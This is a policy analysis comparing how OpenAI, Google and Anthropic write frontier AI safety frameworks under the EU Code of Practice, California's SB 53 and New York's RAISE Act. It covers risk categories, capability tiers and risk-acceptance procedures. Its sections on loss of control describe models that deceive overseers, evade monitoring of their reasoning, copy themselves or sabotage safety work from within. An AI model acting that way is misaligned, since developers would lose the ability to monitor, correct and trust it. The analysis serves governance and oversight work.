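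OpenAI's arrangement also limits what it must publish under the American laws. The company has designated the shorter text as its Californian framework, so it can publish that text in full and comply with SB 53's publication rule. The longer European text appears to fall outside that rule. If OpenAI had used one text for both purposes, it would have had to publish its forecasts and justifications or find a legal ground for redacting each of them.

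Neither Google nor Anthropic describes its published framework as a summary, and the public does not know whether either company has a longer version.

### What Anthropic changed in its voluntary policy

Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and is the best example so far of what a company can change when a separate document covers its legal duties.

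Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards at each capability threshold. Anthropic hoped these commitments would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to write similar policies, and it says both happened. It also hoped that at each threshold, companies and governments would agree that a danger was real and act on it together, but that mostly did not happen.

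Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that this would go against the policy's purpose.

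Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for GovAI, compares it with the earlier policy. Anthropic had described that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, and the new version drops the language. At higher capability levels, the earlier policy also required security strong enough to stop state-level thieves, which is now a recommendation to the industry.

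Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, which had been a capability under "active assessment" but never a formal category. Anthropic does not explain the removals in the policy. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer considers these risks likely to lead to catastrophe.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also took on new duties, including a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals that it calls non-binding. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, as long as the cost is comparable.

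The value of the pause commitment is debatable. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from a regulator, but they do not expect the same reaction to a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was binding.

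Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the following three months, according to its version history. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit, but did not commit it to doing so. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave new powers over outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

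The compliance framework now covers a broader range of risks than the voluntary policy, including those the voluntary policy had dropped. In July 2026 Anthropic listed cyber, radiological and nuclear threats under the compliance framework. Its shorter list for the voluntary policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. When Anthropic introduced the two-document arrangement, it said that the voluntary policy would reflect best practice even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

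Anthropic dropped the pause language from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but similar promises still apply to it elsewhere. As a signatory to the Code, it is still subject to the fourth commitment, on acceptable risk, and in July 2026 it still listed the Seoul commitments among those it was working to meet. Both documents contain the unconditional version of the promise, though they get much less attention than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

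A single document would probably not have prevented the rewrite. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and Anthropic did so on the day of the rewrite. Using separate documents did keep the old pause language outside SB 53's penalties for the eight weeks between the law's start and the rewrite. In December Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their safety practices. Anthropic was open about dropping the pause language, but the law did not require it to be, because Anthropic had chosen to keep that language in a separate document.

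### Whether the companies needed two documents

The companies defend the separation in similar terms. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. In the new document, OpenAI adds that the voluntary Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework could therefore still apply to a model that turned out to be dangerous but was trained with too little computing power to fall under either law.

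Liability under SB 53 is an obvious further reason, though neither company mentions it. The arrangement also has an administrative advantage, because Anthropic could issue four versions of its policy between February and May without treating each as a change to its legal framework.

GovAI researchers consider the separation unnecessary. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* refers to an earlier post for the argument and "tentatively" welcomes Google's decision to keep one framework. They are right about coverage, because the laws list what a framework must contain, and nothing in those lists prevents a company from adding further risks, stricter safeguards or models below the compute threshold.

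It is harder to decide whether the extra promises should be enforceable. One reason for a separate document is that companies may cut any enforceable promise down to what their lawyers will accept, and could promise more in a document that isn't enforceable. But they may also drop unenforceable promises under competitive pressure, which is a reason to put everything in one document.

The record so far supports both fears. Anthropic removed the pause language from its voluntary policy for competitive reasons, even though SB 53 did not apply to that policy. OpenAI's compliance framework repeatedly uses "may". Google's single framework avoids conflict between two texts, but it is vague on governance and incidents, and readers cannot tell which sentences Google regards as legal commitments. On balance, the GovAI researchers have the better case, because one text at least lets regulators and the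 public judge a company by the same promises, though the advantage is small if that text contains little that anyone could enforce.

### METR's attempt at one text for two laws

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a practical test of whether one document can serve both Europe and California. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and released it for anyone to copy. The version of August 2025 drew on the Code and on METR's own survey of company policies. In November METR added SB 53 and coloured the text by its source:

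- the Code's specific list of contents for a framework, or the AI Act itself;
- the Code's general requirement to describe all present and planned measures;
- SB 53;
- no direct legal source, which covers example methods, processes related to the Code's later commitments, and best practice.

California's law required few changes to the framework's structure. The November version keeps the Code's sequence of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them, followed by safeguards, testing, reporting and responsibility. The most visible addition is a section on reporting the risks of internal use.

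The colours also show how much depends on interpretation. METR takes the Code's general requirement to mean that a developer must describe how it will meet the second to sixth commitments, which make up most of the chapter's technical content. A company that read the requirement more narrowly could write a far shorter framework. The material with no direct legal source is there partly because the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice. Whether a company has met that standard can't be determined with a checklist.

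METR warns that its example may not fully comply with either law, and says it does not believe the text is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. It also leaves some of the most demanding passages blank, such as the justification for when a developer will run its lighter tests. The example shows that one structure can cover both sets of requirements, but not that a company's finished text would satisfy both regulators.

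OpenAI's compliance framework supports the same conclusion, since the company uses this one document under both laws. But the laws differ on who may read the text, so a company that wants to keep its forecasts and justifications confidential has a legal reason to write a full European version and a shorter public one. It has no comparable reason to keep its voluntary promises in a third document.

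New York's RAISE Act will add further requirements from January 2027. METR finished its example a month before Hochul signed the act, but the act covers the same list of subjects as California's law, so the example's structure should work for New York too. Its level of detail may not be enough, because New York's wording is stricter and a sentence saying that the company "may" consult outside experts would be a weak answer to it. OpenAI says its framework is designed for "various" frontier AI laws, "including" SB 53 and the Code, which leaves the company free to offer the same text in New York.

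## Systemic risk and the four risk categories

The laws cover different harms, so a company that writes one document for several of them has to decide which harms to include. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad and has no numerical threshold. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds for casualties and dollar damage and applies only to a few causes, and New York's law covers the same risks. The clearest difference is harmful manipulation, which the Code requires every signatory to assess and the state laws leave out.

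### The European definition

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reprints the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and breaks it into three conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
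- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use it.

The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a systemic risk. A risk to fundamental rights can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

The definition also moves with the technology, because the most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities. Suppose that only the best model can help a novice make a pathogen today, and that every cheap model can do so in two years. A company could then argue that the risk is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, although the danger would have grown. The Code rules out that argument for four risks, which it specifies by name:

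- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier to bring about, or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or seeks power.
- Cyber offence: a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, for example by automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.
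- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person. The Code gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

A signatory must treat all four categories as systemic risks, whatever its own view of them. For each one, it must write scenarios, gather outside information, test the model, work out how the harm could happen and estimate the risk.

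### How signatories must look for other risks

In addition to the four specified risks, a signatory must list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm and concentration of power. The signatory must also consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.

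The company then analyses each risk on the list and decides which ones are systemic. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities or reach, materialises faster than anyone can respond, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or can be caused by only a few people, though none of these features is essential. The company also considers possible sources of the risk, for which the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 "propensities" (tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as resisting changes to its goals) and 13 further factors, such as access to tools and weak protection against theft.

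This process leaves the company a good deal of discretion. When assessing risks to public mental health, for example, a signatory with hundreds of millions of users would have to consider whether heavy use of its chatbot harms them, and that number of users would count towards calling the risk systemic. But the company could drop the risk from its list by arguing that people also become dependent on much weaker chatbots, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

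The Code demands more than most company frameworks did in 2025. Those frameworks tended to keep to predefined risk categories, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But the Code's process for identifying risks is still largely a review of known kinds of harm, separate from its open-ended testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) places this process under the classification of known risks.

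OpenAI and Google both say they look for further risks, but neither names a fifth category. OpenAI writes that it has "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, lists the kinds of people and institutions it may consult, and then gives the Code's four categories. Google follows the Code's steps more closely. It identifies potential risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which could be significant or severe. In doing so, it considers its models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" (affordances are what a model's setting allows it to do), which are also the Code's main headings for sources of risk. Google also says it continues to assess whether other areas of risk exist.

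The imaginary developer in METR's example framework goes further by publishing the specific risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. OpenAI and Google make no such promise in their frameworks, so the public cannot tell whether either company considered mental health risks and excluded them or never considered them.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

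SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident is only part of its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must also come about in one of the ways that METR lists in its summary of the law:

- through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- through a cyberattack that an AI system conducts autonomously;
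- through murder, assault, extortion or theft that an AI system commits autonomously;
- through an AI system that evades the control of its developer or user.

METR lists the same target risks for New York's RAISE Act as for California's law, so a company that covers California's definition doesn't need to add any categories for New York.

The Code and California's definition look similar on CBRN weapons and loss of control, but they differ on cyberattacks. The Code covers models that enable attacks, including attacks by people, while California's definition, as METR summarises it, covers attacks that the AI system carries out autonomously. If a criminal gang used a model to find weaknesses in hospital networks and its members then carried out the attack, the risk would count under the Code but probably not under California's definition, however large the damage.

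Even if California added manipulation to its list of causes, most campaigns to swing an election would not meet its threshold of a single incident with 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Such a campaign might work through millions of small contacts over several months, without killing anyone or destroying any property. The Code can cover these campaigns because the AI Act counts harm to society and to fundamental rights.

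### How OpenAI merges the definitions

OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the European and the Californian legal terms, as does METR's example framework. This makes sense because the European concept is broader. Most incidents that meet California's definition would also harm public safety or security on a scale that matters under the AI Act.

But OpenAI explains the broad term "systemic" with a narrow example, which uses California's figures for deaths and property damage but omits serious injuries. This probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI also states that "systemic" includes everything either law covers. Still, anyone who used the example as a working test would miss harm to fundamental rights and an incident that injured hundreds of people but killed none.

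OpenAI takes its four categories from the Code, and its descriptions of CBRN and cyber risks repeat much of the Code's wording. Its cyber category therefore covers help to human hackers as well as autonomous attacks. For loss of control, OpenAI takes the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" from the Code and adds two items that are on California's list: evasion of a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

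Classifying these crimes under loss of control doesn't quite work. A fraudster could tell an AI agent to extort money from thousands of people and leave it to run. The agent would commit extortion autonomously, so California's definition could apply if the losses were large enough. But nobody would have lost control of the agent, because it would be doing what its user asked. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control describe how autonomous a model is, how well it deceives and whether it can escape monitoring. An obedient agent that committed crimes on request could score low on deception and evasion and still do the harm that California's lawmakers had in mind. The Code instead lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk.

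OpenAI also covers the parts of CBRN unevenly. It builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and its upper tiers describe only those. OpenAI says it leaves nuclear weapons largely aside because the necessary knowledge is classified, and fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain. METR's example framework also leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tier, on the grounds that radiological weapons would cause relatively few deaths. These are reasonable grounds for a lower priority, but the Code specifies all four kinds of threat, so a signatory still has to analyse the nuclear and radiological ones. OpenAI promises only to continue developing its threat models for them.

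### The terms Google and Anthropic use

Version 3.1 of Google's framework does not use the term "systemic risk". Google refers to "severe" risk and, since April 2026, to a lower level of "significant" risk, and gives no figures for either. Some of its other language is much closer to European law. Google describes its framework as addressing severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the term the AI Act uses to define systemic risk. The glossary that Google added in April describes frontier models as showing "significant generality" and performing a wide range of "distinctive tasks". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, uses the phrases "significant generality" and "distinct tasks".

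Such close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Google seems to have consulted the Act while avoiding its central term, "systemic risk". Google does not explain the choice, but it may have avoided the term because calling a risk "systemic" would concede that the Act's legal duties apply, whereas calling it "severe" commits the company to nothing outside its own document.

Google's definition also differs from the Act's in substance. Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models from any developer. Google counts a model as frontier if its general capabilities are close to or exceed those of "other Google models", so its best model would come under its framework even if Google fell behind its competitors.

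Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as a framework for managing "catastrophic risks". It used the same term when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, and its descriptions of that framework, then and in July 2026, do not use the term "systemic risks". Anthropic did use "systemic risks" in a public statement about the Code, where it wrote that the Code's frameworks would describe how companies assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that this includes assessing catastrophic ones. It thus treats catastrophic risk as part of systemic risk, as OpenAI and METR do in practice.

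Anthropic also lists "AI sabotage" next to loss of control. The Code has no such category but covers the danger, so the difference is one of wording. METR's example framework places sabotage under loss of control and describes it as a model undermining a company's security, safety research or monitoring from within. The Code's security appendix also mentions sabotage by models, treating models as a possible insider threat.

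| | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | "Systemic" for both | "Significant" and "severe" risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Weapons | CBRN attacks and accidents | CBRN weapons | CBRN, mainly biological and chemical | CBRN | CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks that a model enables | Attacks that an AI system conducts autonomously | Attacks that a model enables | Attacks that a model assists | "Cyber offense" |
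| Control | Loss of control | Evading control; autonomous crimes | Loss of control, including autonomous crimes | AI research and misalignment | Sabotage and loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required | Not covered | Listed, without tiers | One exploratory level | Not listed in December 2025; listed by July 2026 |

The Anthropic column describes its compliance framework. "Misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

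### Harmful manipulation as a test of the Code's influence

The American laws don't cover manipulation, so finding it in a company's framework is better evidence of the Code's influence than finding the other categories. In mid-May 2025, none of the three companies tracked manipulation as a category in its framework. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but removed it in April 2025, and Anthropic left persuasion out of the version it published in May. Google added a level for harmful manipulation in September, seven weeks after the Act's duties began to apply. OpenAI listed manipulation in its compliance framework in May 2026, and Anthropic had it on its list by July.

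The best evidence that the Code caused this is where the companies put the new category. On its July 2026 web page, Anthropic lists manipulation under the compliance framework but not under the voluntary policy. If Anthropic had simply become more worried about manipulation, it would have had good reason to add it to the voluntary policy, which is supposed to reflect what the company considers best practice. OpenAI also brought the subject back in a document written for regulators, and used the Code's term instead of its own earlier one, "persuasion".

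The case is weaker for Google, which has only one framework. Google says it chose its risk areas, including manipulation, based on early research. That may be true, and Google also helped draft the Code, so the company and the drafters may have been responding to the same research. But Google's wording also resembles the Code's. Google's manipulation level applies to a model that can change "beliefs and behavior" in "high stakes contexts" over its interactions with people. The Code refers to behaviour or beliefs, high-stakes decision-makers and interactions over many turns.

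The pattern has other possible explanations. OpenAI was partly returning to something it had done before, and Anthropic's compliance framework may have covered manipulation from the start. Companies may also have copied each other. Google warns that its manipulation level is exploratory, "subject to further research" and open to substantial change. OpenAI used nearly the same words six weeks after Google's latest version. OpenAI's warning refers to "this risk tier", although its document contains no tier for manipulation. OpenAI may have borrowed the sentence, or its unpublished European framework may contain such a tier.

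The companies' commitments also differ widely. When a Google model reaches the manipulation level, Google has to assess the remaining risk, support that assessment with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and obtain internal approval before general release. This written commitment is limited because the level applies only to harm "at severe scale", which Google does not define, and because Google has no lower level for manipulation as it has for CBRN and misalignment. Google also treats manipulation only as misuse, so a model that manipulated its users without anyone asking it to would have to be addressed under misalignment instead.

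OpenAI commits to much less. It leaves manipulation out of its risk estimates and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whom they target, and a laboratory test of one model shows little of that. But monitoring works only while the company can see how people use the model, so it would not help if someone stole the weights. It is also better suited to finding coordinated campaigns, OpenAI's main examples, than to finding one long conversation with an important official, which the Code also covers.

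OpenAI's approach is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which includes model evaluations in the analysis of every identified systemic risk and requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. A signatory may add monitoring, but the Code does not provide for using it as a substitute.

The gap exists partly because the science is immature. METR's example framework has draft tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and sabotage, but for manipulation it has only a note that the developer should define a measurable tier. If an organisation that specialises in evaluations left this part to others, OpenAI's missing tiers don't prove reluctance. However, Google defined a level despite the same immature science, though nobody outside the company could measure a model against it.

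The Code probably explains why manipulation appears in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks, and it may have contributed to Google's decision to include it. The Code has had much less effect on what the companies promise. Of the two companies whose terms are clear, only Google has tied the risk to a release decision. A new category does not prove that a company started new work. Anthropic says on its July page that it also studies election integrity, separately from the risks in its two frameworks, so some of the relevant testing may predate its use of the Code's term.

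## Risk tiers and the decision to accept a risk

After a company decides which risks to cover, it must decide how much of each to accept. The Code prescribes a procedure for that decision but lets the company set the acceptable amount. OpenAI and Google have adopted most of the procedure, and OpenAI also uses the Code's section titles. The companies differ more in how they define their tiers, what they do when a model reaches one, and whether a competitor's carelessness can count in favour of releasing a model.

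### The Code's procedure

The EU's Code requires a full assessment of each model before it goes on the market, and another whenever something materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company works through four steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using outside information and tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
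3. It compares the results with the risk tiers in its framework, allows for a safety margin, and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the risks are acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it withholds or restricts the model as necessary, adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

A company that adds a filter must return to the first step and assess the model again with the filter in place, rather than assume that the filter has solved the problem. It must also act if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

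A signatory must define its tiers by what a model can do, although it may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to deceive. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the Code's four specified categories. It therefore needs tiers even for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four.

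METR's example framework includes a measurable draft tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer that wanted a safety margin could treat the tier as reached at four hours. The Code gives three reasons for such a margin: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' frameworks vary in the size of these margins and the frequency of testing.

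A company may still release a model that reaches a risk tier. For example, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen may pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards reliably stop novices from getting that help. The decision therefore depends on what the company means by "acceptable", and under the Code it need only describe and justify its criteria. The Code also allows verbal risk estimates, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they defined the amount of risk they would tolerate, and none scored as much as 25 percent.

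### OpenAI's three tiers

Four section titles in OpenAI's compliance framework match the titles of the Code's second to fifth commitments word for word. Google uses its own terms and a slightly different order.

| Step in the Code | OpenAI's section | Google's step |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Systemic risk identification | Risk identification |
| Analyse them | Systemic risk analysis | Inherent risk assessment |
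| Decide whether they are acceptable | Systemic risk acceptance determination; Risk tiers | Risk acceptance determination (its last step) |
| Add safeguards if necessary | Safety mitigations; Security risk management | Risk mitigation |
| Assess again | No separate section | Residual risk assessment |

OpenAI has three tiers for each of three risks:

| | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
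|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help no better than public sources, or material help to active operations that use known methods | Minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| Tier 2 | Lets small organisations scale up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks; reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
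| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

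For the first two risks, OpenAI has mostly relabelled existing levels. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model had High biological and chemical capability if it gave novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical capability if it let an expert develop a new threat or completed the whole process without people. Tier 2 and Tier 3 now define these levels in almost the same words, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. For cyber capability, Critical became Tier 3 nearly unchanged, and High became Tier 2 with an added reference to small organisations. Tier 1 had no counterpart in the 2025 version, which started at High, although the 2023 trial version also had lower levels.

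The loss-of-control tiers contain more new material. The nearest category in the 2025 Preparedness Framework was AI self-improvement, which OpenAI measured by how much a model sped up the company's own research. The framework listed deception and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for further research, with no levels for either. OpenAI has now written tiers for a model's ability to deceive and escape monitoring, though it calls them "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement.

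OpenAI's published compliance framework also omits the safeguards required at each capability level. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. The compliance framework has a general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk, but the published version describes what a Tier 3 model can do without specifying the safeguards it would need. The Code requires a framework to describe each tier's safeguards at least in outline, which OpenAI may do in the fuller text it gives the AI Office.

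OpenAI calls its tiers "measurable", but the tables contain no numbers except the year 2021. It runs proxy tests for the dangerous capability and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a tier. Experts then weigh other evidence before the company decides. A regulator with those preset scores could check whether OpenAI followed its procedure, but OpenAI does not publish them in the framework.

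OpenAI's approach to the safety margin is more specific. It treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later tools and techniques may draw out more. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a demanding rule, but OpenAI presents it as an example of its past practice and does not promise to follow it every time.

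### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical cyber level, the first of its models to reach that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the decision using the term "Critical" from OpenAI's voluntary policy. The compliance framework defines Tier 3 in nearly the same way, so Astra should also be a Tier 3 model under that framework.

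Identifying the risk would have been simple because cyber offence is one of the framework's four fixed categories. OpenAI would then have had to test Astra against its threat scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It would have had to make the same estimates for weapons and loss of control, because a full assessment covers the whole model.

The classification appears to have followed the cautious rule about thresholds. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the critical level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Under the compliance framework's reasoning, that uncertainty was enough to treat Astra as a Tier 3 model more than three weeks before the formal announcement.

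OpenAI then had to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level or withhold the model. It released Astra with restrictions, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The Code's examples of safeguards include both training a model to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users.

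The framework also required OpenAI to document why it considered the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. For the European market, this justification belongs in the Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time of release. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must submit an interim version with the justification straight away. The public classification and restrictions do not show how much risk OpenAI thought remained or how large a margin it applied.

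The pause in August went beyond anything OpenAI explicitly promises in the compliance framework it wrote for regulators. That framework says a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that an unacceptable risk should stop both, but it firmly prohibits only deployment. The Code's rule is broader because it also covers development and use. OpenAI's voluntary 2025 Preparedness Framework was also stricter, since it called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI's reported conduct on Astra was therefore closer to the Code and the Preparedness Framework than to the compliance framework.

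The Code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. Astra has reached Tier 3 for cyber offence, which is the highest tier in OpenAI's framework of May 2026, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier to comply. Without one, it also cannot make the required forecast of when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. OpenAI may have added a tier to its European text.

### Anthropic's tiers

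Anthropic's compliance framework also has tiers, and its changelog shows how the company has used them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in companies' safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog from version 2, dated 24 July 2026. The changelog refers to four "systemic risk categories", so Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses the European term in the document it wrote for SB 53.

Version 1.1 of Anthropic's framework, dated 2 March 2026, revised the tiers in all four categories and introduced the harmful manipulation category, with "nascent" tiers, about ten weeks after the framework first appeared. This puts Anthropic closer to the Code on manipulation than OpenAI, which lists it without tiers.

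Anthropic's other changes closely follow its voluntary policy. Tier 2 for sabotage and loss of control covers models that automate AI research and development. Anthropic revised this tier on 8 June to reflect the threat better and to clarify how the company applies it, then again on 24 July to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The June update also changed the threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons, thirteen days after Anthropic revised the same threshold in the voluntary policy.

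The voluntary policy therefore gives some idea of what may follow when a model reaches a tier. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic promises, whatever its competitors do, to keep at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. These include automated filters, access controls and security measures. For automated research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its public roadmap. For high-stakes sabotage, it promises to describe the model's capabilities and how it monitors the model. These last two promises require planning and explanation but set no standard that the safeguards must meet. The compliance framework could attach different safeguards to its tiers.

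Readers cannot easily tell whether the revisions made the tiers stricter or looser. Anthropic says the June change to the weapons threshold would make it "better track the threat model of concern", which could be true of a stricter or a looser threshold. Readers would need the old text to find out, but *Silent Revision* found that versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 were not available on the portal where Anthropic hosts the framework. The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why a framework has changed. Some of Anthropic's entries give a reason, such as matching the voluntary policy, but others give none, and the entries describe most of the changes only in outline.

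### Google's two kinds of threshold

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe, though only two areas have both kinds of level.

| Risk | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Actors with low to medium resources gain enough help to create a material risk of significant harm | The same actors gain enough help to add expected harm at severe scale |
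| Cyberattacks | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Exploratory level |
| AI research and misalignment | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | AI progress speeds up substantially because of the model; at a higher level, the model can replace any team at Google that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

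The process has five steps. Google first identifies the risks. It then assesses what the model could do without safeguards, using "early warning evaluations" to judge how close the model is to each level. It applies safeguards if necessary, and then assesses the risk that remains. For a model at a Critical level, it must support this assessment with a safety case. Finally, an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

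The Critical levels date from the first version, and earlier versions also had alert thresholds, which signal that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April version added the Tracked levels, the governance section, the glossary, and a defined check for whether an updated model has gained enough capability to need reassessment. It also arranged the older elements into the five steps. The Tracked levels are the most important addition, because Google had previously tied its safeguards mainly to severe harm.

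That post, by a GovAI researcher, points out that Google's two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The stealth level is also vague, and Google does not say which tests would show that a model had reached it. Both criticisms are more serious under the Code, which requires tiers to be measurable. Google defines its levels partly by how much harm a capability would cause, so applying them requires predicting what attackers would do as well as testing the model.

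Google's alert thresholds serve as its safety margin. When a model crosses one, Google must assess the model more closely and prepare a response, which may include moving the threshold if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. Moving it is reasonable if the original test was too easy, but a threshold that Google can move after a model crosses it gives outsiders little assurance, particularly when they cannot see where it was.

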